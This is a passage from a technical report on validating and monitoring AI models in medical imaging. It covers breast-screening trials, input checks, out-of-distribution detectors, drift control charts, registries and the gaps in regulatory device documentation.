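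Finding more cancers at screening could just mean finding more harmless ones, so interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are an important test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a sensitivity of 80.5% with the model and 73.8% without it. Interval cancers were 12% less common with the model. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result is good evidence against the worry that single reading would miss more cancers.

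GEMINI took place in the same Scottish service as the 2023 study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 10,889 women. Every woman had the usual double reading, and the readers could not see Mia's output. When Mia flagged an examination for recall and the readers did not, two or three senior colleagues reviewed the examination.

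Mia sent 1,345 examinations to this extra review. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised detection by 10.4%, or about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

| | MASAI | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Aged 40 to 80, in southwest Sweden | Mostly aged 50 to 70, in north-east Scotland |
| Machines | One type of mammography machine | Hologic Selenia Dimensions, software version 1.10 |
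| Model | Transpara | Mia version 3 |
| Readers | Moderately to highly experienced radiologists | Routine double reading, with senior readers for the extra review |
| What happened live | Reading with the model's support | The extra review only |

GEMINI found its extra cancers in live screening, but its workload savings come from a simulation. In the simulated workflow, Mia replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need recall. This saved an estimated 31% of human reads at most, even with the extra review. That estimate assumes one person does the extra review. The study used two or three, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%, respectively. The simulation also cannot show whether first readers would become less careful without a human second reader.

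The results also leave out many of the women who attended. An IT fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia. The service's detection and recall rates were almost the same with and without the fault, so it probably had little effect on the results. Mia's exclusion criteria ruled out another 1,260 women. The results do not apply to women who meet those criteria, and the gain would be smaller if averaged over everyone screened. The researchers do not yet have three years of follow-up, so they cannot calculate how many cancers both Mia and the readers missed.

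Because of what they learned from the earlier study, de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the mammography machines during GEMINI. This in effect enforced a validity condition, and the good results were obtained in a service that enforced it.

Yet GEMINI did not strictly match the conditions under which Mia's thresholds were calibrated. The thresholds came from older images made with software versions 1.7 and 1.8, but the machines now ran version 1.10. The manufacturer had recommended recalibration, but the team could not fit it in. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study, and the researchers mention the software as one possible reason. A strict input check on the version would have stopped the study, which turned out well. The change did little harm partly because Mia could not recall anyone by itself, and the senior readers dismissed 96% of its extra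 suggestions, most of them within 30 seconds.

Results elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* lists a German study of 463,094 women, in which cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and a Danish programme in which detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI. These comparisons were not randomised, but chance or selection is unlikely to explain all of them.

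This is good evidence that AI can help in breast screening, but much weaker evidence that a particular product will help at a particular hospital, because each programme tested its own combination of model, machines and workflow. As *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out, an evaluation of Transpara 1.7.0 does not support a claim about Transpara in general. Several of the studies in that review did not report which version they tested, so a hospital could not tell whether their results apply to the version it uses.

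### Should every hospital test for itself?

De Vries and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a service should validate a model and its thresholds in each new clinical setting before using it. The results above strongly support this. Mia's preset threshold would have recalled nearly half the women in Aberdeen, and the London services needed new thresholds within weeks. A hospital relying on published averages would also have expected better results than a breast-screening unit in Derby found. In the unit's own evaluation, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, AI software recalled more women than human readers did and missed significantly more cancers.

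One objection to local testing is that it wastes effort. *Ethical AI in Radiology* (Perkins, 2026) reports a talk by Kicky van Leeuwen, who works on a register of medical AI products. More than 20 of about 70 Dutch hospitals have software that detects fractures, and each tests it on its own patients first. Van Leeuwen questioned whether this is sustainable, since no hospital would repeat the trials of an approved drug or retest a new CT scanner on its own population.

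The comparison with drugs has limits, as van Leeuwen accepts. A model's inputs depend on equipment and processing that change often, whereas a drug stays the same when a hospital updates its computers. But the objection about cost stands. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), 37% of radiology departments say AI has increased their workload and 56% say it has made no difference. De Vries and colleagues doubted that many centres had the data or expertise to recalibrate a model, and called for a national framework with representative datasets.

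The two sides disagree much less once they specify what a hospital should test. The recall rate is easy to check because it needs no diagnoses. If a model should recall 13% of women but has begun to recall 30%, the hospital can expect about 60 recalls in 200 examinations instead of 26, and will rarely mistake one rate for the other. A busy service could detect the change within days by running the model without using its results in patient care.

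Checking sensitivity takes far longer. In the Swiss study, images from the Philips machines included 35 cancers over two years. At that rate, collecting the 150 cancers that Kelly and colleagues suggest as a minimum for one group would take more than eight years, and the machines' software would almost certainly change in that time. If every hospital had to validate sensitivity locally, many would run tests too small to detect anything but a very large drop in sensitivity.

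It would make more sense to pool the cancer cases from all hospitals that use the same model version, machine and software, and to have each new hospital run only the less demanding check. The sensitivity claim would then rest on the pooled test and on a supporting claim that the new hospital's images and patients resemble those in the pool.

Whether this would work depends largely on how well thresholds transfer between hospitals with identical equipment. De Vries and colleagues called for independent tests of this, and their own results are partial evidence. After calibration, Mia's recall rate still ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% across five machines of the same model in one service. That difference is real but small compared with the effect of the software upgrade.

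Pooling suits breast screening better than most uses of imaging, because a screening programme invites nearly everyone in a certain age group. Hospitals that receive patients by referral can differ much more from one another, as the ovarian-tumour centres did, so they have a stronger reason to collect their own outcomes.

The College also recommends a national system, but for monitoring models after deployment. It says in the same document that many tools would need fine-tuning with local population data. This fits well with pooled testing if fine-tuning means adjusting a threshold, but if it means retraining the model, each hospital would have a version that no other hospital had tested, and the pooled results would no longer apply to any of these versions.

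## Checking during clinical use that the conditions still hold

A hospital can rely on a pooled test only while its own equipment, software and patients still match those in the pool. Automated checks for this can read the descriptive fields in each image file, measure how much each image differs from the training images, or compare batches of images or outputs with earlier ones. Checks on single images can reject an unsuitable examination before anyone acts on the model's output. Batch comparisons take longer, but they can detect changes too slight to notice in one image.

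### Metadata rules

A metadata rule compares a field in the image file with a stated limit. The screening hospital's input check might accept an examination only if the woman is aged 50 to 70, the views are the standard ones, the machine is scanner A, and the scanner's software is a version that the test covered. Such a rule takes little computation and always gives the same result for the same input, and staff can easily find out why it rejected an image.

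Turning a loosely worded condition into a limit that software can test is harder. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. The method starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, traces the conditions that could lead to it, and gives each condition a unit and a range. The ranges are then refined with simulated drives. In the paper's example, the acceptable level of vehicle lighting depends on the angle of the sun. Imaging conditions could interact in the same way. For example, the lowest safe radiation dose might depend on breast density, which a list of separate limits would not capture.

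The hospital also has to decide what happens to an image that fails a rule. In guidance published in March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists describes a hypothetical emergency department with an AI tool that moves abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is not approved for children, so it does not move the scan of a child with a brain haemorrhage. The radiographer notices the abnormality but assumes the tool will deal with it, and the report comes several hours late. The tool stayed within its validity condition, and the harm arose because staff did not know the condition existed. The department then moves every child's head scan to the top of the list automatically, which is a good solution because it does not depend on the model. However, a hospital may struggle to write the age rule, because suitability for children is unclear for 41% of devices, according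 to a finding the College cites.

Fields can also be empty or wrong. If somebody entered the wrong view, a side-on chest x-ray could reach a model meant for frontal ones. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) presents a check that works out the view from the image itself. It was right for 97.5% of images, and every image it flagged was a side view.

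The Aberdeen upgrade is a reason to track software versions with particular care. UK departments must now keep an inventory of the software that helps them interpret x-ray and CT images, including its current version and the year they installed it. The required entries, as the College lists them, do not include the scanner's own software, so a complete inventory would not have revealed the upgrade.

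*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new model of slide scanner as a "major change" that calls for full revalidation, but allows a smaller check after an upgrade to the same model. The Aberdeen upgrade would have needed only the smaller check, although it roughly tripled the recall rate. That check would probably still have caught the increase, because it includes confirming that the algorithm's outputs stay stable. The guide suggests running the same slides through the old and new systems. A hospital cannot x-ray women twice for this comparison, so it would need the x-ray machine's stored raw measurements instead.

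Some conditions are not recorded in any metadata field. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a mole before photographing it, and the ink can make a skin-cancer model less accurate. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that metadata do not reveal such marks, so a check has to examine the image itself.

### Distance from the training images

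Before a network gives its answer, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. A common type of detector measures how unusual those numbers are:

1. Run the training images through the model and record their features at one layer.
2. For each class, such as cancer and no cancer, calculate the average features. Also calculate how much the features vary and how they vary together.
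3. For a new image, calculate the distance from its features to the nearest class average.
4. Flag the image if the distance exceeds a cut-off, such as the distance that only 5% of familiar images exceed.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the new image's features, μ the class average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records the variation from step 2. If the features are unrelated to one another, this means dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1. An image that is 10 above average on the first has a distance of 1, which is ordinary. An image that is 5 above average on the second has a distance of 5, which is very unusual.

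*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. Its three benchmarks are built around models that classify cells in tissue slides, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and brain MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The "similar but unfamiliar" images in the table include images of other tumour types, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. Here the AUC measures how well a detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

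| Detector | What it measures | AUC, slides from another scanner | AUC, similar but unfamiliar images | False-positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Mahalanobis distance at many layers | 0.99 | 0.96 | 12% |
| ViM | Late features combined with the model's outputs | 0.60 | 0.81 | 49% |
| MDS | Mahalanobis distance at one late layer | 0.59 | 0.79 | 51% |
| MSP | The model's confidence in its answer | 0.53 | 0.53 | 92% |

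*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) defines the figure in the last column as the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues instead fix the share of familiar images handled correctly at 95%, so their figure is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses.

The surgical model's confidence was almost useless for detecting unfamiliar images. When it identified a grasper, a common gripping instrument, its confidence averaged 79% on familiar images but 94% on images from robotic operations on pigs, which were not in its training data.

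Only MDSEns did well on slides from another scanner, the result that matters most for a documented regime. It uses the network's early layers, which respond to simple properties that a new scanner changes, such as edges and colours. It did much worse when only the type of cell changed, so Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its overall score may mislead. They also tuned the detectors on samples of similar but unfamiliar images, which a hospital would not have for an unknown change. Li and colleagues argue that only a few of a network's features help to detect any particular kind of outside image, and that a detector usually cannot identify those features without seeing examples.

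Suppose the screening service had a detector that caught 95% of unsuitable images and wrongly flagged 12% of suitable ones. Among 10,000 examinations, of which 500 were outside the documented regime, the detector would stop 475 of the 500 but also 1,140 suitable examinations. If it instead wrongly flagged 49% of suitable examinations, it would stop 4,655 of them, and the service could not use its model for about half the women it screens.

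Much better figures often come from easier tests. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy and a 2% false-positive rate for a detector tested on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images (photographs, x-rays and non-medical pictures). The paper acknowledges that the test included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which would be harder to tell apart from the training images. A hospital is also far more likely to receive a damaged MRI scan than an unrelated photograph.

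Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks and found an exception to the usual assumption that the more an image differs from the training images, the easier it is to detect. With a model that classifies skin lesions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. Most of the other detectors also did worse on marks that looked unlike the part of the image the model relies on. To rule out the possibility that the photographs themselves caused the difference, they recoloured the colour charts that appear in some of them and tested those images too.

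This probably happens because the formula gives little weight to directions in which the training images already vary a lot, and colour changes lie mostly in those directions. A hospital that tested its detector only with red ink would therefore overestimate how well it detects ink in general.

### Disagreement between models

A hospital that buys a commercial model usually cannot see its features, but it can run other models on the same image and compare their answers. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* for an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five networks of different designs to do the same task. Each network gives its own yes or no, and the share that agree with the product determines whether the radiologist should have more, the same or less confidence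 in the product's answer. The table gives the results for 2,919 scans.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 35% of the scans with any disagreement and on 9% of the rest, so disagreement is a useful sign of error. But disagreement also occurred on 848 scans that the product had read correctly. More seriously, the product missed 60 bleeds, and on 21 of those scans all five networks missed the bleed too. Unanimous errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Networks trained for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent opinions would be.

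The benefit also depends on how common bleeding is. Where 30% of patients had a bleed, the gain in accuracy from checking doubtful negative results outweighed the added false alarms. At 5%, the false alarms outweighed the gain, because 98% of the product's negative results were already right. Breast screening, where about 1% of women have cancer, would be an even harder setting for this method.

For models that outline structures, a second network can also predict the quality of each outline. Its developers train it on images paired with good and bad outlines and the Dice coefficient of each. For a new image, it estimates the Dice coefficient without an expert's outline, and the hospital can send any outline with an estimate below 0.8, say, to a person for correction. The second network is also a learned model, so it needs its own validity conditions and may fail on the same new scanner as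 the model it checks.

### Does "unfamiliar" predict "wrong"?

A detector that recognised every unfamiliar image could still predict errors poorly. The retinal system was right for 62 of 116 patients on a scanner it had not been trained on, while the product in the CT study missed faint bleeds on ordinary scans. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at finding wrong outputs.

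In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed experimentally that a monitor can raise an alarm over changes that don't affect the outputs of models that read chest x-rays. The last layer of such a model calculates each output as a weighted sum of its features. With 1,024 features and only a few outputs, the features can change a lot while every sum stays the same. The researchers made six such changes and compared batches of 200 images. No output changed, so a monitor that tracked outputs was correct to raise no alarms, but one that tracked features raised an alarm all six times.

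They then altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and lower contrast, and ran two models on each version, giving 60 cases. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Calibration, meaning how well a model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, improved in 22 of the 60 cases.

Changes in the average output best predicted how much the models' probabilities would worsen, but a feature measure better predicted a fall in AUC. Both models had AUCs below the study's minimum of 0.75. Two better models gave similar results. With them, the feature monitor missed six changes that altered the outputs, while the output monitor caught the four largest.

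Hospitals should monitor more than a model's outputs. Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, point out that output monitoring cannot detect a change that makes a model less accurate but leaves the overall pattern of its outputs the same. For example, if a model missed 15 more cancers and raised 15 more false alarms, the share of women it flagged would not change.

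### Conformal prediction on shifted data

Conformal prediction is meant to control errors directly, but its guarantee depends on new cases being exchangeable with the calibration cases. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) tested detectors of computer-generated chest x-rays, using a conformal threshold set on one American collection to limit false alarms on genuine x-rays to 5%. On 957 genuine x-rays from another collection, one detector raised 568 false alarms (59.4%), and a second, built on a medical image model, raised 152 (15.9%). An input check calibrated at one hospital could similarly reject most patients' images at another. This failure is easy to find, because the new hospital knows that its x-rays are genuine and can count the false alarms without needing diagnoses.

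A change in the patients can break the guarantee even when the images of each disease look the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* demonstrated this by drawing a new test set from the original images with different proportions of each diagnosis. Coverage then fell below its target. Some invented figures explain why. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 99% of healthy patients and 60% of ill ones. If 20% of patients are ill, coverage is

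0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.91

and if 50% are ill, it is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80

The paper recommends adjusting the calibration set to match the expected mix of diagnoses, which a hospital could estimate from past records. This would restore average coverage, but coverage could still be lower for ill patients than for healthy ones.

Other subgroups have the same problem. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) used hospital records, not images, and found that the standard method met its 90% target overall but fell short in several clinically important groups. It proposes a way to improve coverage for such groups without naming them in advance.

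One way to protect the guarantee is to remove unfamiliar images before applying it. The system in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* produces conformal predictions and also checks whether each tissue slide is within its scope. Its detector had an AUC of 0.96 and caught 91.9% of out-of-scope slides at a setting where nine out of ten flagged slides were out of scope. The proportion of correct flags would be lower in a laboratory that receives few out-of-scope slides, because false alarms would make up more of the flags. The 8% of out-of-scope slides that the detector misses would still get a prediction set, but the guarantee would not apply to them.

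### Monitoring whole populations

Drift monitoring often relies on control charts, which manufacturers have long used to check product quality. A chart plots a figure, such as the share of women the model flags each week, with limits that mark its normal range. A point outside the limits raises an alarm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that the aim is to keep false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as quickly as possible.

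Suppose the mammography model normally flags 10.7% of women and the hospital screens 500 a week. The weekly figure then has a standard deviation of

√(0.107 × 0.893 / 500) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. Limits three standard deviations from the average run from about 6.6% to 14.8% and give a false alarm roughly once in seven years. A new scanner that pushed the rate up to 20.7% would almost certainly trigger an alarm in its first week. But a rise to 12% would take about 40 weeks to detect on average. With limits at two standard deviations, it would take about six weeks, but the hospital would get a false alarm every five months or so.

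When clinicians correct a model's output, their correction serves as a reference almost immediately. Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, logged both the outlines a model drew for radiotherapy planning and the outlines clinicians finally used. Over six months, their control charts flagged 93 outliers, 16 sudden shifts and one gradual drift. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, combined control charts with measures of image features, which need no reference.

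The most informative study of drift in real hospital images is Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues' *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). They used 239,235 chest x-rays taken at a hospital group near Toronto between 2016 and 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. Their monitor compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. Using both image features and the model's outputs, it detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, although the model's average AUC hardly changed.

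The stable AUC offers limited reassurance. It was an average over findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, but not COVID-19, so it did not measure how well the model worked for patients with the new disease. The reference labels also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such labels too.

The researchers also created artificial shifts by adding more patients of one kind. The number of images mattered a great deal:

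| Artificial shift | Images in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More men | 500 | Not detected, even with a 50% increase |
| More men | 4,000 | Detected at a 40% increase |
| More patients aged 18 to 35 | 4,000 | Detected at a 5% increase |
| More patients over 65 | 4,000 | Detected at a 30% increase |

The researchers could not explain why some groups were much easier to detect than others. A large hospital might collect 4,000 new chest x-rays in days, but a small one could take months. This kind of monitor is therefore good at detecting a pandemic but poor at detecting a modest change in who attends a small clinic. Scanner changes may be easier to detect, since the feature comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues found most of them in batches of only 250 mammograms.

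### Waiting for cancer outcomes

None of these monitors measures how many cancers a model misses, and that information arrives slowly. If a software update makes the model flag more women, the hospital can see the increase the same week. Biopsy results for the recalled women follow within weeks and show whether the extra recalls were false alarms. But a cancer that both the model and the radiologists missed may not be found until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening, which in the UK is normally three years later. By then the hospital may have read thousands of other women's mammograms under the same conditions.

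Human readers shorten part of the delay, because when they find a cancer that the model cleared, the hospital has a confirmed miss within weeks. This comparison is usable only if the readers decide before seeing the model's output, and it still underestimates the model's misses because the readers will miss some of the same cancers.

Hospitals that remove the human reader lose this early evidence. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that routine discrepancy audits are no longer possible when no radiologist reads the image, and suggests having radiologists re-read a random sample of the x-rays that the AI called normal. This is sensible, but the sample has to be large. If the AI is wrong about two in every 1,000 of these x-rays, radiologists must re-read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding even one error.

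### Monitoring in practice

Everyday monitoring is less developed than the research suggests. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), who have put 17 imaging algorithms into use at the Mayo Clinic, found few published accounts of practical experience.

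The Royal College of Radiologists tries to improve on this in its guidance. It asks each department to name a person responsible for monitoring and to check three things: whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. It also advises departments to track how often the AI and radiologists disagree, compare results across scanners, and be especially careful after any update.

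In one of its case studies, a hospital installed a new version of an AI tool that measures lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. Staff noticed discrepancies and audited scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. For about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

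The audit does not show which version was right, and the new one may have been better. In an assurance case, the disagreement undercuts the old version's test results as evidence about the new one. The hospital could have found the disagreement before the update by running both versions on stored scans, which requires no diagnoses and exposes no patient to risk.

The College also gives the hypothetical example of a hospital auditing an AI tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest x-rays. If disagreement between the tool and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the hospital might review the affected cases and monitor the tool more closely until it knows the cause. This could be an overreaction, depending on the size of the audits, which the example does not specify. With 100 cases in each audit, disagreements rise from three to eight, and a difference that large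 would occur by chance about one time in eight. With 500 in each, they rise from 15 to 40, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even then, the radiologists might have changed rather than the tool.

The simpler of the two audits the College outlines starts from the x-rays the AI flagged. It can measure how many flags were correct, but it cannot find collapsed lungs that the AI missed. A department that has time only for this audit should not use it to support a claim about sensitivity.

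A single hospital often has too few cases to interpret a change, which is the best argument for a shared registry. The American College of Radiology launched one, Assess-AI, in November 2024. It collects AI results with patient demographics, examination details and information from the radiologist's report. If ten hospitals upgraded the software on the same model of scanner and their AI results all shifted in the same week, a registry with these data could reveal a pattern that each hospital might dismiss as chance. The registry would need to record the scanner's software version to identify the upgrade as the cause.

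The registry is still at an early stage. According to an undated report, Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were joining. The registry compares AI results with radiologists' reports, which are opinions, so a cancer missed by both the AI and the radiologist counts as agreement. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which sets out steps for facilities to follow.

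### Which claim should an alarm reopen?

An alarm is useful only if somebody knows what it casts doubt on. The screening service's assurance case could link each alarm to a claim in advance, as in this illustration:

| Alarm | Claim to reopen | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The metadata rule rejects 12% of examinations instead of 5% | At least 95% of examinations are inside the documented regime | Look for new equipment or a new clinic |
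| Image features shift across a whole week | Later examinations resemble the tested ones | Ask about software, protocol and dose |
| The share of women flagged doubles | The model clears at least 88% of healthy women | Compare with the human readers' recall rate, then review the threshold |
| Readers find more cancers that the model cleared | The model detects at least 75% of cancers | Stop relying on negative results until a review is complete |
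| Staff find unsuitable images that passed the input check | The check stops at least 80% of outside examinations | Find out what the images have in common and repeat the trial |

The responses differ because the alarms are evidence about different things. Badea and colleagues likewise suggest that a shift in features justifies investigating how the hospital acquires and processes its images, while a signal tied to accuracy can justify human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version.

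Kore and colleagues' results illustrate what can happen when an alarm is not linked to a claim. A hospital whose monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 might have checked the AUC, found it stable and dismissed the alarm as false. If the alarm had been linked to the claim that current patients resemble those the model was tested on, the hospital would have had to reopen that claim, and a stable AUC for other diseases would not have been enough to close it. Without a link, staff may also treat every alarm as a fault in the model, or raise the threshold until the alarms stop, while every claim in the assurance case still appears to be supported.

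This gap seems to be common. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems in many fields and found that existing mechanisms rarely connect signals from a running system to the people accountable for it and to the evidence that it complies with requirements.

Other claims, by contrast, have no alarm that could reopen them. Nothing in the table would reliably detect a decline in how well technicians position the breast, even though such a decline raised the miss rate from 20% to 35% in the earlier example. The hospital could have an experienced radiographer grade the positioning in 100 examinations every few months and reopen the claim if the grades fell. If it cannot spare the radiographer, it should record positioning as a residual doubt, provided reviewers agree the risk is small enough to accept.

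## What product documents and safety records state

An alarm can reopen a claim about scanners only if someone has recorded which scanners the claim covers. A hospital using a commercial model has to get that information from the manufacturer. Several groups of researchers have recently checked how much of it appears in the public documents for AI devices.

### What public documents leave out

The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for the AI devices it authorises. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) examined the FDA's list of these devices when it had 1,614 entries, about a quarter of which were scanners and other imaging systems with built-in AI. The AI in these systems typically helps with tasks such as reconstruction and noise reduction, so a hospital may depend on a learned model without ever having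 thought of it as an AI product.

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence that the devices were trustworthy (*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 that the agency authorised in 2024. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) read the official leaflets for the 20 AI radiology products that Japan's national regulator had approved by the end of 2024 (*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*). An older American survey, reported in AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, covers 151 imaging algorithms cleared up to 2021.

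| Information about the test | Documents that give it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Makes of scanner | 4 of 20 (20%) | Kikuchi and colleagues |
| Machine specifications | 8 of 151 (5.3%) | AuntMinnie |
| Number of sites | 127 of 691 (18.4%) | *Benefit-Risk Reporting* |
| Number of patients or images | 323 of 691 (46.7%) | *Benefit-Risk Reporting* |
| Patients' sex | 73 of 168 (43.5%) | *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* |
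| Patients' race or ethnicity | 26 of 168 (15.5%) | *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* |
| Tests at several sites, on several devices or on external data | 174 of 1,105 (15.7%) | Salih and colleagues |

Salih and colleagues give the last figure as 33.5% because they exclude 586 summaries in which they found no relevant evidence. Both counts include any summary that describes at least one of these kinds of test, so a hospital might still not learn whether the test included its make of scanner.

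Public documents describe the input a model accepts more fully than the data it has been tested on. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined public documents for 14 radiology products on sale in Europe. The documents specified the input for all 14, but named the instruments or devices used to acquire the training data for only two.

Three of the 20 Japanese leaflets give results by scanner maker. One of these leaflets is for a program that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans. The program found 69% of the nodules on both Siemens and Canon scanners, but it made 2.9 false marks per patient on Siemens scanners and 1.3 on Canon ones. A hospital with Siemens scanners that saw only the overall figure of 1.8 would underestimate the extra work for its radiologists. The test had only 232 cases across four makers, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. By contrast,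 the leaflet for a program that retrieves similar past cases states only that the program met a 70% success criterion in a test on 30 cases.

In Salih and colleagues' sample, the share of summaries with evidence about fairness between patient groups rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with tests across sites, devices or datasets peaked at 45.5% in 2024 and then fell sharply. Manufacturers may be responding to widespread concern about demographic bias, while equipment gets less attention.

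These surveys count only what manufacturers disclose, so they can miss testing that went unreported. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics sometimes infer weak validation when the real problem is poor disclosure. According to AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, Diab and Lotter found it surprisingly difficult to establish what evidence the FDA receives, partly because its framework is intentionally flexible. The agency may well have seen details that its summaries omit.

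This correction is fair, but it does not help a hospital much. Without the details, the hospital cannot infer from "the FDA cleared this model" that the model works on the hospital's scanner. In an assurance case, the missing information is an undercutting defeater, which the manufacturer could resolve by answering a question.

### Can journal articles fill the gap?

A hospital can also look for published studies. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) found 545 studies that validated 252 commercial radiology products, but 135 of those products had only one study each. Only 77 of the studies gave both patient numbers and product results for groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. Newer studies were no more likely than older ones to report such results.

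An overall result can hide a very poor one for a particular group. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity that a group could have by supposing that every missed patient belongs to it:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Here S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients who have the disease. In their example, a chest x-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where 47% of the patients were women. If men and women were equally likely to have the disease, the sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%.

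The possible range is much wider for a smaller group. The mammography model in the running example detected 80 of 100 cancers. If 25 of the 100 were in very dense breasts, all 20 misses could have been among them, in which case the model detected only five of the 25. A hospital that has only the overall figure cannot rule out this worst case.

### Suitability for children

A patient's age is one of the easiest validity conditions to document and check, since image files normally record it. Yet a 2025 study by Brendan Kelly and colleagues, cited by the Royal College of Radiologists, found that suitability for children was unclear for 41% of AI radiology devices. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (2026) describes a review that found only four of 213 radiology devices clearly labelled for use in children.

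The pattern is similar across medicine. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026), Zapotoczny and colleagues examined 952 submissions to the FDA. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 42 were specifically for children, 102 carried an all-ages label, and 565 (59.3%) had no age indicator.

Even a clear label does not establish that anyone has tested a device on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* also gives figures for 149 devices labelled for paediatric use in 2024:

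| Validation data | Devices |
|---|---|
| Included children | 28 (18.8%) |
| Adults only | 22 (14.8%) |
| No information | 99 (66.4%) |

The labels of the 22 devices validated only on adults allow use in children, which the evidence does not cover. An input check based directly on these labels would let children's images through. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to have the manufacturer confirm in writing which patients it has trained and validated a model for. This is the right thing to ask, because if a hospital asked only about approval, the manufacturer could truthfully answer "yes" for any of the 149 devices.

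### One condition in three documents

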